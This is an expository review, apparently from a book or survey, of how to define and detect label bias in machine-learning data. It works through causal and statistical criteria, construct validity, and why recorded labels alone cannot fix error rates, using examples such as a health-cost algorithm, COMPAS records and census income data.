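Holding more variables fixed can create a difference between groups where there was none. Suppose that all doctors miss 10% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, regardless of group, and that half of each group's cases are severe. Group B lives next to a specialist hospital and uses it for everything, while group A goes there only with severe cases. Doctors at the specialist hospital then miss 10% of group A's cases and 20% of group B's, although the overall rate is 20% in both groups. The choice of hospital is a "collider", a variable that two others (here, group and severity)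 both influence, so group and severity become associated among the specialist hospital's patients. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, warn that adjusting for a collider can introduce bias.

They also point out that leaving an arrow out is a strong assumption, because it rules out an effect on anyone. Fawkes and colleagues analysed COMPAS, a well-known dataset of US criminal records, assuming that everyone recorded as reoffending had reoffended but that some reoffenders had escaped detection. Under these assumptions, the data allowed a range of values for a model's false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it fails to identify. When they removed the arrow from a person's features to the recorded label, the range shrank to a single value, because the reoffenders who were caught were then a random sample of all reoffenders in their group.

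### Labels that follow the construct and labels that precede it

The definitions so far treat the label as a trace that the construct leaves behind. Disease leads to a diagnosis, and offending leads to arrest. Sometimes the order is the reverse, as when a clinic wants to predict strokes but uses high blood pressure, one of their causes, as its label. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias*, propose a different criterion for each order:

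- If Y* causes Ỹ, the label is biased when Ỹ depends on G given Y*.
- If Ỹ causes Y*, the label is biased when Y* depends on G given Ỹ.

When the construct comes first, the criterion is the general form of the definition, which for yes-or-no labels is a difference in error rates. When the label comes first, it is biased if people with the same label have different chances of the outcome depending on their group. The blood-pressure label would be biased if, among patients with high blood pressure, one group had a higher rate of stroke than another. Mhasawade and colleagues compare this with a rule from medical research that a trial can use a short-term measurement in place of a long-term outcome only if, once we know the measurement, also knowing the treatment does not help predict the outcome.

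The two criteria can give different results for the same data. Suppose that in both groups 20% of true positives are labeled negative and 10% of true negatives are labeled positive, but the base rates are 50% and 10%. Among 1,000 people in the group with the higher base rate, 400 of the 500 true positives and 50 of the 500 true negatives have a positive label, so a positive label is right 89% of the time (400 of 450). Among 1,000 people in the other group, 80 of the 100 true positives and 90 of the 900 true negatives have one, so it is right only 47% of the time (80 of 170). The labels are unbiased if the construct causes the label, because the error rates are equal, but heavily biased if the label causes the construct, because a positive label is right much less often in the second group.

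The disagreement can also run the other way. Suppose that 90% of positive and 90% of negative labels are right in both groups, but half of the first group and only a tenth of the second have a positive label. A label that precedes the construct would then be unbiased, but one that follows it would be badly biased, because the missed-positive rate is 10% in the first group and 50% in the second.

If every combination of true and recorded label can occur, both conditions for an unbiased label can hold together only when the groups have the same base rate. An analyst who faces unequal base rates and imperfect labels therefore has to decide whether the target causes the recorded label or the reverse, and can't do so from the numbers alone. For the university, course grades are an effect of success if success means understanding the subject. If success means getting a good job, and employers look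 at grades, then grades are partly a cause of success, and the equal error rates of the earlier sections are no longer the obvious condition to require.

Causes are usually things that someone could change, at least in principle, and Suzuki and colleagues advise researchers to specify what hypothetical change they have in mind before drawing an arrow from race or sex. Mhasawade and colleagues use a double-headed arrow between group and label to represent unobserved influences on the label that are distributed differently across groups. In the health-cost case, they point to structural racism that limits Black patients' access to care, so race itself need not affect costs.

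### A criterion based on equal calibration

Mhasawade and colleagues also propose a statistical criterion that doesn't mention arrows. Let s be the best possible prediction of the recorded label from a person's features and group, P(Ỹ = 1 | X, G). The label is biased if, for some pair of groups g and h,

P(Y* = 1 | s, G = g) ≠ P(Y* = 1 | s, G = h)

A model that predicts the label as well as possible is not equally calibrated against the construct across groups. Equal calibration against the construct is closer to what a decision-maker cares about. A hospital that applied one cutoff to the model's score would in effect require different levels of need from different groups.

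The graphical criterion does not imply the statistical one. Suppose a clerk mislabels exactly half of the people who are truly positive and half of those who are truly negative, in both groups. The error rates are equal across groups, so the label is unbiased by the graphical criterion. But the label contains no information about the construct, and the best prediction of the label is 0.5 for everyone. If the base rates are 50% and 10%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 50% chance of being truly positive in one group and a 10% chance in the other, which makes the label biased by the statistical criterion.

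A label can also count as biased under the graphical criterion but not the statistical one. Suppose the features reveal perfectly who has a disease, there are no false positives, and the records miss 10% of cases in one group and 30% in the other. The best prediction of the label is 0.9 for sick people in the first group, 0.7 for sick people in the second, and 0 for everyone healthy. Equal calibration against the construct holds, because the score already shows who is sick and knowing a person's group adds no further information. But a hospital with a cutoff of 0.8 would still turn away every sick person in the second group, which is a good reason not to rely on the statistical criterion alone. The statistical criterion also depends on the features available, whereas the error rates of the labels don't.

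We need further assumptions to get from the graph to calibration. One is related to "faithfulness", the assumption that variables connected by an open path are associated, so effects never cancel exactly. The clerk example violates faithfulness because the true label affects every recorded label but the effects cancel. Epidemiologists disagree about whether to assume faithfulness routinely, according to Suzuki and colleagues. Mhasawade and colleagues say that their results also need conditions on the form of the model and on how the label depends on the construct, and they leave the exact statement of these conditions to future work.

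Some conclusions need no such assumptions. They hold for any model, provided that the features influence the later of the two variables (Y* and Ỹ) only through the earlier one, as in all the graphs in the paper:

| Order | Label unbiased by the graph if | What a calibration test on Ỹ can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Y* causes Ỹ | Ỹ is independent of G given Y* | Unequal calibration against Ỹ proves unequal calibration against Y* |
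| Ỹ causes Y* | Y* is independent of G given Ỹ | Equal calibration against Ỹ proves equal calibration against Y* |

An unbiased label that follows the construct can therefore show that a score is unfair, but not that it is fair. If the unbiased label precedes the construct, it can show only that a score is fair. When the label is biased, the graph alone guarantees neither conclusion. For labels that follow the construct, the calibration theorem of Zhang and colleagues largely fills both gaps, but only by adding assumptions about the errors.

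### The simulation

Mhasawade and colleagues checked their reasoning on simulated data. For each of four graphs they generated 10,000 people in two equally likely groups, trained a separate model on each label using half of them, and measured calibration on the other half. Their first graph has three labels that follow the construct. The paper gives the equations that generate the labels, and the error rates follow from them:

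| Label | π0 in the two groups | π1 in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 28%, 28% | 50%, 50% |
| Unbiased and noisier | 45%, 45% | 50%, 50% |
| Biased | 18%, 2% | 50%, 90% |

The model trained on the biased label was equally calibrated against that label, but not against the true outcome or either unbiased label. The model trained on the true outcome was equally calibrated against both unbiased labels, but not against the biased one.

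None of these labels is good. Even the better unbiased one marks half of all true negatives as positive. The unfair model's violation was still detectable with both unbiased labels, but it was smaller with the noisier one, as expected, because equal error rates shrink gaps. If the true share of positives at some score differs by 40 percentage points between the groups, the difference is about 9 points in the less noisy label and 2 points in the noisier one. With a few hundred test cases, an auditor could easily miss a difference of 2 points.

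In the other three set-ups, an earlier label caused the outcome and a later label resulted from it. When only the earlier label was biased, a positive value meant an 82% chance of the true outcome in one group and 98% in the other, and a negative value meant 50% and 90%. A model trained on the earlier label failed when tested against the true outcome, while one trained on the later label passed. The results reversed when only the later label was biased, and both models failed when both labels were biased.

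These results match the theory, but the researchers generated the data from the same graphs they used to derive the theory. The simulation checks the reasoning under rather extreme error rates, and it can't show whether the labels in a real dataset follow any of these graphs.

### Adding race to the health-cost model

For a more realistic test, Mhasawade and colleagues used the synthetic version of the health-cost data, which the original researchers released so that others could reproduce their results. The data cover 48,784 patient-years and 160 variables. Mhasawade's team treated medical spending as a biased label for health and the number of active chronic conditions as an unbiased one, and trained a lasso model (a form of linear regression that drops less useful features) to predict spending.

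When the model did not use race as a feature, White patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions, so the model was not equally calibrated for the two groups on either measure. A developer who trusted the cost label would conclude that the model overestimated Black patients' costs and would try to correct it. An obvious way to do that is to add race as a feature.

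The researchers did this, and it worked by the developer's standard. At the 55th percentile of the score, above which doctors consider patients for the extra-care programme, Black and White patients now had equal average costs. But the gap in chronic conditions was wider than before.

For example, suppose a model that doesn't use race predicts a cost of $7,000 for each of two patients, one Black and one White, who have identical medical records. If Black patients with such records tend to cost less because they get less care, a model that uses race might predict $6,500 for the Black patient and $7,500 for the White one. These predictions of cost are more accurate, but they lower the Black patient's priority even though both patients are equally ill.

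This comparison changes only race, unlike the earlier one between models with 150 and 128 features. It still depends on recorded chronic conditions being an unbiased measure of health, although those records are also affected by who gets a diagnosis.

### Different treatment "solely" because of group

The definition in *How to be fair?*, by Favier, Calders and colleagues, is causal because it applies only when people are treated differently "solely based on their sensitive feature".

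Favier and colleagues' formal model starts with a fair world, in which everyone has a true label. A hidden variable then determines whether each person's label flips, with a probability that depends only on the true label and the group. The two probabilities are π0 and π1. In practice, this is the familiar model of errors that depend on class and group. Favier and colleagues combine it with one of two assumptions about the fair world. Under "statistical parity", the groups have equal base rates. Under "We're All Equal", people with the same features have the same chance of a positive true label, whatever their group.

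They illustrate the difference with an invented dataset of 100 people:

| Degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

At every level of education, women receive positive labels at two thirds the rate of men. This fits "We're All Equal" if label bias turns a third of women's positive labels negative and leaves all other labels unchanged.

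Statistical parity doesn't fit the data. The model requires errors to be equally likely at every level of education, so false positives among men would show up among those with bachelor's degrees, and missed positives among those with doctorates. Neither appears, so the men's labels must be right and their base rate must be 71% (45 of 63). The records can have missed at most a third of the women who are truly positive, because 67% of the women with doctorates have a positive label. The women's base rate is then at most 41%, and label bias of this kind can't account for the rest of the gap. The argument holds only if small counts are taken as exact probabilities and errors don't vary with education. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about errors is a simplification that may not match the real world.

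Taken literally, the word "solely" excludes many cases that the basic definition includes. It excludes the two hospitals, since each treats all its patients alike. It also excludes the mature students whose grades suffer because they have jobs, and arrest records that differ between racial groups only because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. Pulse oximeters don't qualify if the groups are races, because the device responds to skin pigment, but they might if the groups were skin tones. The causal definition still covers the kind of difference that researchers look for when they send employers identical applications under different names.

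Under the formal model, by contrast, whether a case counts as label bias would depend on which columns the dataset has. If the records include the hospital as a feature, the two-hospital example does not fit the model, because errors depend on the hospital as well as the group. If the records omit the hospital, and it is unrelated to the other features among people with the same group and true label, the same patients fit the model perfectly, with missed-positive rates of 14% and 26%.

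Unlike the basic definition, the verbal one also covers the case where both hospitals treat group B worse but the overall rates are equal, since people are still treated differently because of their group.

Favier and colleagues' definition fits the health-cost algorithm least well, although they offer it as an example of label bias. Some of the difference in spending may come from discrimination by doctors, but some probably comes from poorer patients' difficulties in reaching care. To that extent, the definition would not count the algorithm as a case of label bias.

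## Why a verdict needs a named construct

Every definition of label bias so far, causal or statistical, contains Y*. Nobody can apply one to a dataset without first saying what Y* is, which is why Li and colleagues wrote in 2022 that label bias "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone". Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Label bias is a relation between the observed label and a construct of interest, compared across groups.
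2. A dataset contains the observed label but not the purpose for which someone will later use it.
3. People can use the same label for several purposes, each with its own construct.

The same labels can be biased for one use and unbiased for another. A dataset's documentation often explains why someone collected it, but that purpose doesn't settle what a new model should predict. For example, insurers compile claims records to pay bills, and developers later use those records to predict illness.

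Li and colleagues point out that census income data reflect women's lower wages and unpaid domestic work, and that this is not in itself a problem with the data. If the records are correct, both error rates are zero for both sexes when a tax office wants to predict who earns more than $50,000. But if an employer uses the same records as a sign of skill, and women are as likely as men to be highly skilled, the records could miss a much larger share of the skilled women than of the skilled men, as they did in Li and colleagues' simulation.

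If a researcher put income labels to a third use, measuring socioeconomic status, the labels might be biased between age bands, however accurately they recorded pay. Jacobs and Wallach note that wealthy college students often have low incomes but good access to healthcare.

Naming the construct is necessary for a verdict but not sufficient, because the data may still not reveal how the labels relate to it.

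### Declaring the label to be the target

If the verdict depends on the chosen construct, a developer could apparently eliminate label bias by declaring the recorded label Ỹ to be the intended target Y*. The label's error rate would then be zero in every group by definition. The makers of the health-cost algorithm could have said that it was meant to predict costs, and that it did so about equally well for Black and White patients.

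That would have been roughly true, but hospitals were using the predictions to decide who should get extra nursing. To justify this, they would still have had to argue that costs are a good measure of the need for care. Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence for such a claim, which social scientists call construct validity, into seven parts:

| Kind of validity | Question | Costs as a measure of care needs |
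|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Mostly. Very ill patients tend to be expensive. |
| Content | Does the measure include what belongs to the construct, and only that? | No. Costs also depend on access to care. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Only partly. A count of chronic conditions selects different patients. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else as well? | Yes. Costs differ by race among equally ill patients. |
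| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Unequally. At the same predicted cost, Black patients were sicker. |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know about the construct? | Doubtful. Poorer people tend to have worse health, but trouble reaching care lowers their costs. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Healthier White patients get places ahead of sicker Black patients. |

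Jacobs and Wallach discuss health costs under most of these headings. The entries for convergent and hypothesis validity extend their reasoning with findings from Obermeyer and colleagues. Validity in this sense is a matter of degree, and a score can easily pass some of the tests for the wrong reason. For example, a score based on arrests will probably agree with other arrest-based scores because they share the same flaw.

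Their illustration of discriminant validity is weaker than it looks. They find it surprising that only 18% of the patients selected by the algorithm were Black, given how much worse Black Americans' health is. But Black patients made up only 12% of the people in the study, so the 18% figure doesn't show a problem by itself. The better evidence is that equally ill Black and White patients had different costs.

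If a developer names cost as the construct, recorded costs measure it well. One way to check that choice is the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues that Guerdan and colleagues recommend in their 2023 paper. The developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and considers what concerns would remain. A perfect forecast of costs would still put some healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients. If the hospital objects to that, cost is not what it wants to predict.

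The hospital might answer that its aim is to save money. That aim is coherent, but total cost is still a poor target for it, because extra nursing can't prevent every expense. The costs the programme could prevent would be a better target, and in Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison of training labels, training on that target also selected more Black patients. Anyone who still objected to the choice of patients after that change would have to challenge the hospital's aim. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate such aims openly, as questions of values, because the people affected can't easily take part when the choice is hidden in a formula.

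A decision can also determine which hypothetical outcome matters. A college that offers tutoring to struggling students needs to know who would fail without it. Suppose each of two groups has 100 students who would fail without tutoring. The college tutored 60 of them in the first group and 20 in the second, and half of those it tutored passed as a result. The records show 70 failures in the first group and 90 in the second. These records are accurate about who failed, but as labels for who would fail without tutoring, they have missed-positive rates of 30% and 10%. For a loan or bail decision, the relevant outcome is instead what would happen if the person received the loan or was released.

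Guerdan and colleagues include such cases in what they call "target variable bias", a systematic difference between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the label in the data. They list five sources:

- errors in measuring the outcome
- the effects of past interventions
- outcomes that are visible only after certain decisions
- past decisions that favoured some kinds of people
- unmeasured factors that influenced both the decision and the outcome

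Like label bias, target variable bias depends on a stated target, but its definition doesn't mention groups. If tutoring had rescued 20 of the 100 students in each group, there would be target variable bias but no label bias. Guerdan and colleagues also reviewed 72 experiments on how people use algorithms to make decisions. In 66, the researchers assumed the label and the target were the same.

The available data often shape the choice of target. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. They typically tried outcomes they already had, and weighed validity against criteria such as simplicity and how well a model could predict the outcome. If a candidate did badly, they might swap it for another. This is risky because an outcome can be easy to predict and still be a worse measure of the original aim.

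The interviewers don't regard the practice as simply careless. Some interviewees found good solutions that an advance plan would probably have missed, and few had the resources to collect new data. But a team that writes down its construct at the start can at least check each replacement against it.

### When people dispute the construct

In Guerdan and colleagues' 2023 framework, the target is what human experts want to predict, but experts may disagree. Members of a hiring committee can have different ideas of merit, and readers can differ over whether a joke is offensive. If the target Y* has no true value, it is unclear what would count as a label error.

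Some researchers hold that nobody can properly measure a construct until there is a single accepted understanding of it. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that people state which understanding they are using. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) show why stating it matters with an experiment in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*. They asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for four kinds of bias. For each kind, they gave every participant one of three definitions from the research literature, in a short or long version.

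Average ratings for "linguistic bias" in articles from the same set of 300 were 3.77 on a six-point scale when the definition concerned slanted word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that can obscure who did what, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Longer explanations of the same idea made little difference. The gaps between definitions were smaller for the other kinds of bias, about a third of a point for gender bias and a fifth for political bias. Four language models given the same task were mostly more sensitive to the definition than people were. GPT-4o's average ratings for linguistic bias differed by up to 1.47 points between definitions.

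People given the same definition still disagreed about individual articles. Their agreement was 0.56 for political bias and 0.11 for gender bias, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The experiment can't show label bias because it did not compare social groups, but it does suggest that columns called "linguistic bias" in two datasets may measure different things.

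Researchers can deal with a disputed construct by stating each version and judging the labels against all of them. Suppose a company's staff disagree about whether merit means current performance or potential. If the company's ratings miss more of one group's deserving candidates under both definitions, the labels are biased whichever definition is right. If the results differ, an auditor can report both and leave the choice of definition to the people responsible for hiring. The drawback is that each version needs its own evidence.

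Another option is to model the disagreement. Chew and colleagues treat a human label as depending on both the property the labeller is judging and the cognitive, contextual and social factors that affect the judgement. A researcher who keeps every labeller's answer can redefine Y* as the share of some population who would find a tweet offensive, a quantity that has a true value even if offensiveness does not.

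The researcher must still choose the population. Suppose 20% of people who speak African American English would find a certain tweet offensive, compared with 60% of other people. In a population where a tenth speak the dialect, 56% would find the tweet offensive. In one where half speak it, 40% would, so the majority verdict changes from offensive to not offensive.

Researchers can also avoid calling any label an error. They might report that workers who know about a tweet's dialect are less likely to call it offensive, without saying which workers are right. They then can't calculate a missed-positive rate, so they can't find label bias. This approach suits projects that ask labellers for their own opinions. When a project instead asks labellers to apply a written rule, they can misapply it, so "error" has a clear meaning. Wessel and colleagues cite work by Röttger and colleagues showing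 that these two kinds of project produce very different hate-speech datasets from the same posts. A social media company eventually has to choose between conflicting labels, because it must remove each post or leave it up.

Using a gold-standard label still requires choosing a construct. According to Li and colleagues, many tasks have no unique gold standard, including some in radiology and misinformation detection. In their study of tweets, the gold standard was labels from workers told to consider context. Someone who thought a platform should ban certain words in any context would have chosen a different standard, and might have found less bias in the same crowd labels. The gold standard also depends on who the judges are. Li and colleagues cite a study by Otterbacher and colleagues in which people who scored higher on a test of sexism were less likely to notice gender bias in image search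 results. A panel of such people would have produced a different gold standard.

### Assumptions that decide the verdict in advance

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguished constructs from observations in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. Their "construct space" contains the qualities on which a decision should ideally depend, such as an applicant's perseverance. The "observed space" contains the available measurements, such as a questionnaire score for perseverance. Their examples mostly concern features, but *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the distinction to labels. In a bail case, the construct could be whether the defendant commits a crime, and the observation could be whether the police rearrest them.

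Friedler and colleagues define "structural bias" as measurement distorting the distances between groups by much more than the distances within them. This resembles label bias, but their formula can understate label bias or miss it. Extra random error within every group makes structural bias look smaller, because the formula divides by the distortion within groups. If one of two groups is truly four points ahead but the records put it four points behind, the distance between the groups is unchanged, so the formula doesn't detect the reversal.

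Because nobody can observe the construct space, Friedler and colleagues argue that any guarantee of fairness rests on an assumption about it. They describe two. "What you see is what you get" means that the observations reflect the construct with little distortion. "We're all equal" means that all groups have nearly the same distribution of the construct. (Favier and colleagues use the second name for a different assumption, which concerns people with the same features.)

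Assuming that the records are accurate, or that the groups are equally likely to succeed, can settle whether labels are biased before anyone has looked for evidence. In the records of the hundred invented students, 50% of school-leavers and 35% of mature students count as successes. Under the first assumption, the gap is real and there is no label bias. Under the second, the labelling created the gap, so the labels are biased. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two assumptions contradict each other whenever the observed labels differ between groups. Both can also be false. If the true rates were 50% and 45%, 5 points of the 15-point gap would be real and the labelling would account for the other 10.

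The claim that groups are equal is incomplete until someone says in what respect. Many people would accept that the men and women in the census data are equally skilled, but their earnings are plainly unequal.

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal" that says the groups may differ, but a decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the differences come from circumstances beyond people's control, such as the quality of local schools. They regard the two readings as mathematically equivalent. The distinction still matters for a verdict on labels, because evidence could refute the first reading, which is a factual claim, but not the second, which is a policy of ignoring real differences.

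Their example of college admissions shows how such a policy can become a choice of construct. A college might want to admit students for what they have achieved, for their potential at birth, or for the abilities they would have had if all social classes had the same opportunities. If poor schools hold some pupils back, exam grades could be an unbiased measure of achievement but a biased measure of the other two.

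Some researchers now state their assumption openly. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the failure to distinguish observation from construct a "category error". It assumes that the data come from an ideal, unbiased distribution and that errors then corrupt the labels at rates that depend on the group. On partly synthetic data, its methods improved both accuracy and fairness, measured against the unbiased distribution. The results can't show whether this assumption holds for a reader's own data.

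### Writing the construct down as criteria

Friedler and colleagues treat the construct as hidden. Isley and colleagues tried to write much of it down. They used the applications to a master's programme in which they had artificially raised men's scores and lowered women's. Their first model used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text without any stated meaning for each number. The embeddings revealed an applicant's gender almost perfectly (AUC 0.996), so the model could learn the artificial advantage. By the researchers' formula, changing an application's gender cues from female to male would raise its predicted score by about 3.9 points when the advantage was largest.

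After the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar cues, a model could still identify gender with an AUC of 0.81.

They therefore replaced the embeddings with a "rubric" of 396 criteria, developed with the programme's admissions staff. Of these, 335 concerned academic record, 39 letters of recommendation, 14 essays and 8 work history. Language models scored each application on every criterion, and a simple statistical model then learned the criteria's weights from the biased labels.

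Changing the gender cues had almost no effect on the rubric model's predictions. Of the methods compared, it also selected the class with the best gender balance and the highest average original score at every level of artificial bias. Models that used embeddings predicted the biased labels more accurately, so a developer who tested only on those labels would have chosen one of them, even though the rubric model was better at predicting the original scores.

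The comparison favours the rubric in one respect. The researchers treated the admissions officers' original scores as the truth, and the officers' colleagues had helped to write the criteria, so it isn't surprising that the rubric predicts those scores. If the staff overlook some strength that is more common among women, the rubric and the scores used to judge it could both miss it. Other measures of the quality of the class gave a similar result, which is some reassurance.

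The artificial bias was also unusually simple, because it depended only on gender. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that real bias could affect the weights. The rubric lists what counts towards merit, but the model learns from the labels how much weight to give each item. If women do more public service, for example, labels biased against women could lead the model to give public service too little weight, even though the rubric never mentions gender.

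## What the observed data leave undetermined

Suppose everyone agrees on the construct, but nobody has measured it. A heart clinic wants to predict which of its patients have heart disease, and its only labels are its doctors' diagnoses. The records show a diagnosis for 30% of the men and 10% of the women. At least two explanations fit:

- Every diagnosis is right. The disease is three times as common among the male patients, and the labels are unbiased.
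- The disease affects 30% of both men and women. Doctors find every case in men but miss two thirds of the cases in women, so the labels are heavily biased.

Under both explanations, 300 of every 1,000 men and 100 of every 1,000 women have a diagnosis, so any calculation that uses only these records gives the same result. A test based on them that flagged a problem when doctors were missing women's cases would also flag one when the records were accurate.

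More records of the same kind don't help distinguish the two explanations. Increasing the sample from 1,000 women to a million would reduce the margin of error for the recorded rate from about two percentage points to about 0.06, but the recorded rate is exactly 10% under both explanations. Testing a model on held-back records doesn't help either, because a model that reproduced every diagnosis would score 100% even if doctors had missed 200 cases in every 1,000 women.

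A second set of labels may not settle the matter. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study models trained on the outputs of weaker models instead of on correct labels. They construct two possible truths that are compatible with the same outputs from two weak models. A student model trained on the first weak model's outputs is less accurate than that weak model under one truth and more accurate under the other. Without some correct labels, any method of telling which truth holds must be wrong at least half the time under one of them, however much unlabelled data it uses. Disagreements between the weak models show how their errors differ, but not what errors they share. Similarly, if two doctors both overlook a disease in women, comparing their diagnoses will not reveal the error.

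### The error rates that fit

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. The clinic's missed-positive rates are not identifiable. Suppose there are no false positives, and let q be the share of a group with a positive label. If b is the group's true base rate, then

q = b × (1 − π0), so b = q / (1 − π0)

The base rate can't exceed 100%, so the missed-positive rate π0 can be anything from 0 to 1 − q, which is 0 to 90% for the women and 0 to 70% for the men. The rarer the label, the wider the range. At the upper limit for women, every female patient has the disease, which is medically absurd but compatible with the records.

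The records don't even fix the direction of the bias:

| Men with the disease | Women with the disease | Cases missed in men | Cases missed in women | Label bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | None |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 67% | More cases missed in women |
| 60% | 10% | 50% | 0% | More cases missed in men |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 50% | None, but half of all cases missed |

Some of the diagnoses may also be false positives. For example, it could be that only 5% of the women have the disease, and doctors diagnose all of them along with about one healthy woman in 19.

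If there are no false positives, the recorded ratio of three to one must equal the ratio of the true base rates times the ratio of the shares of cases that doctors find. If the clinic knew that its doctors found women's cases half as often as men's, it could conclude that the disease was 1.5 times as common in men, but it still wouldn't know how common it was in either group. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) likewise recovers only relative prevalence, and even that requires assuming that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to be true cases in every group.

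### What features can rule out

The clinic also records features such as symptoms. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 women have chest pain during exercise, and that 60 of them have a diagnosis, as do 40 of the other 900. If doctors miss the same share of women's cases whatever the symptoms, that share can be at most 40%, which would mean that all 100 women with chest pain have the disease. It can't be two thirds, because 60 diagnoses would then imply 180 cases among those 100 women.

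In general, let m(x) be the share of people in a group with features x who have a positive label, and let η(x) be their true probability of being positive. If π0 is constant within the group and there are no false positives, then m(x) = (1 − π0) × η(x). Since η(x) can't exceed one,

π0 ≤ 1 − (the highest value of m(x) in the group)

For the clinic's women, this narrows the possible missed-positive rates from 0–90% to 0–40%, and the possible base rates from 10–100% to 10–17%. It rules out the explanation in which 30% of the women have the disease, but the labels could still be accurate.

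False positives complicate this only slightly if their rate is also constant. That rate can't exceed the lowest value of m(x), about 4% here. As long as the labels are better than guesses, the observed data are consistent with any combination of π0 up to 40% and π1 up to that limit. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) states the general result that when errors depend only on the true class, their rates are not identifiable without further assumptions.

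The supplement to *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* explains that the upper limit can be treated as an estimate only if some people in the group are certain to be positive. Using COMPAS criminal records, the researchers estimated what share of reoffenders had escaped rearrest. Assuming that some defendants were certain to reoffend, they estimated that the records missed 12% to 18% of white reoffenders and 7% to 12% of Black reoffenders, depending on the type of model. Under the stronger assumption that the features completely determine who reoffends, the estimates were 54% to 55% for white reoffenders and 42% to 44% for Black reoffenders. The researchers did not trust either set of estimates, because the assumptions were unlikely to hold and the models predicted rearrest poorly.

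Chance can also make the limit look stricter than it is. If the clinic had seen only three women with a rare combination of symptoms and diagnosed all three, an analyst who ignored the small sample size would conclude that its doctors never miss a case.

The limit disappears if the missed-positive rate may vary with the features. Doctors might recognise every case with chest pain but miss most of the others. If 240 of the 900 women without chest pain have the disease and doctors find 40 of them, they miss 83% of those cases. Adding the 60 cases they found among women with chest pain gives 300 cases, of which they missed 200. The missed share is again two thirds, with the same records. At each combination of features, the missed-positive rate can be anything from 0 to 1 − m(x), so the overall rate can again be anything from 0 to 90%.

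The chance that a positive case gets labeled often varies from case to case. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that medical records contain a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor, which depends on the severity of the symptoms and on socioeconomic status. They study "positive and unlabeled learning", where labeled cases are reliably positive but unlabeled ones may be positive or negative. They point out that if the chance of being labeled can vary freely, nobody can tell whether a person lacks a label because they were unlikely to be positive or because positives like them are seldom labeled.

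Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, give the mathematical reason. The probability of a positive label is the probability of being truly positive multiplied by the chance that a true positive is labeled positive. The observed data depend only on this product, so any two probabilities with the same product fit the data equally well. Among the women without chest pain, a 27% chance of disease and a 17% chance that doctors find it fit the records exactly as well as a 17% chance of disease and a 27% chance that doctors find it.

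Their simulations illustrate this. They generated 4,000 people, half of them truly positive, and removed the labels of half the positives. Two features affected the true outcome, and two others affected how soon a diagnosis came and therefore whether the label was missing. A method that used all four features to estimate both probabilities failed completely. The same method did nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels when its labelling part used only the two features that affected labelling. The researchers knew which two features to use because they had designed the simulation.

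### Testing on labels with the same bias

The census experiment by Li and colleagues closely resembles the clinic, since about a third of the men and a tenth of the women have a positive label. The researchers counted some women with negative labels as positive, in effect choosing the explanation with equal base rates. The census records fit that explanation just as well as they fit the assumption that the labels are right. But choosing one gave the researchers a target for checking conclusions drawn from the labels alone.

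They were studying active learning, in which a program chooses the cases that people should label next, because labels cost money. They compared five ways of choosing:

| Strategy | Which case gets the next label |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any unlabelled case, at random |
| Uncertainty sampling | The case about which the current model is least certain |
| Adaptive sampling | With a set probability, a random case from the group with the worse results so far, and otherwise any case |
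| Adaptive sampling with uncertainty | As in adaptive sampling, but the least certain case instead of a random one |
| Fair active learning | The case with the best combination of uncertainty and expected improvement in fairness |

The last three aim to reduce unfairness, which they measure with the observed labels.

For each dataset, the researchers made ten random splits, with 70% of the cases available for training and 30% for testing. In the census experiment, they began with labels for five men and five women and added one label at a time, up to a limit of 200. In the tweet experiment, they began with labels for five tweets in African American English (AAE) and five others, then added ten labels in each of 60 rounds. After each addition, they compared the model's test predictions with both the observed labels and the target, which for the tweets was the gold-standard label.

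In both experiments, the accuracy gaps shrank on the observed labels but grew against the target. The census results for true positive rates were even more misleading. On the observed labels, fair active learning began with a higher rate for women than for men, and the two rates were about equal after 80 new labels. A team might have stopped there, believing it had removed the disparity. But against the simulated target, women had the lower rate from the start, and the gap kept growing.

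The wrong group appeared disadvantaged in the observed labels, so adaptive sampling would have directed extra money to labels for men and for tweets not in AAE. Comparing the five strategies on the observed labels was also misleading. In both experiments, uncertainty sampling looked the fairest on those labels but was the least fair against the target.

Some of these patterns follow from how the researchers built the census target. A rule that predicted a low income for everyone would agree with about 90% of women's recorded labels and 67% of men's, because high incomes are rarer among women. The rule would appear more accurate for women even if every label measured the target correctly. It would be right for 67% of each group when judged against the simulated target.

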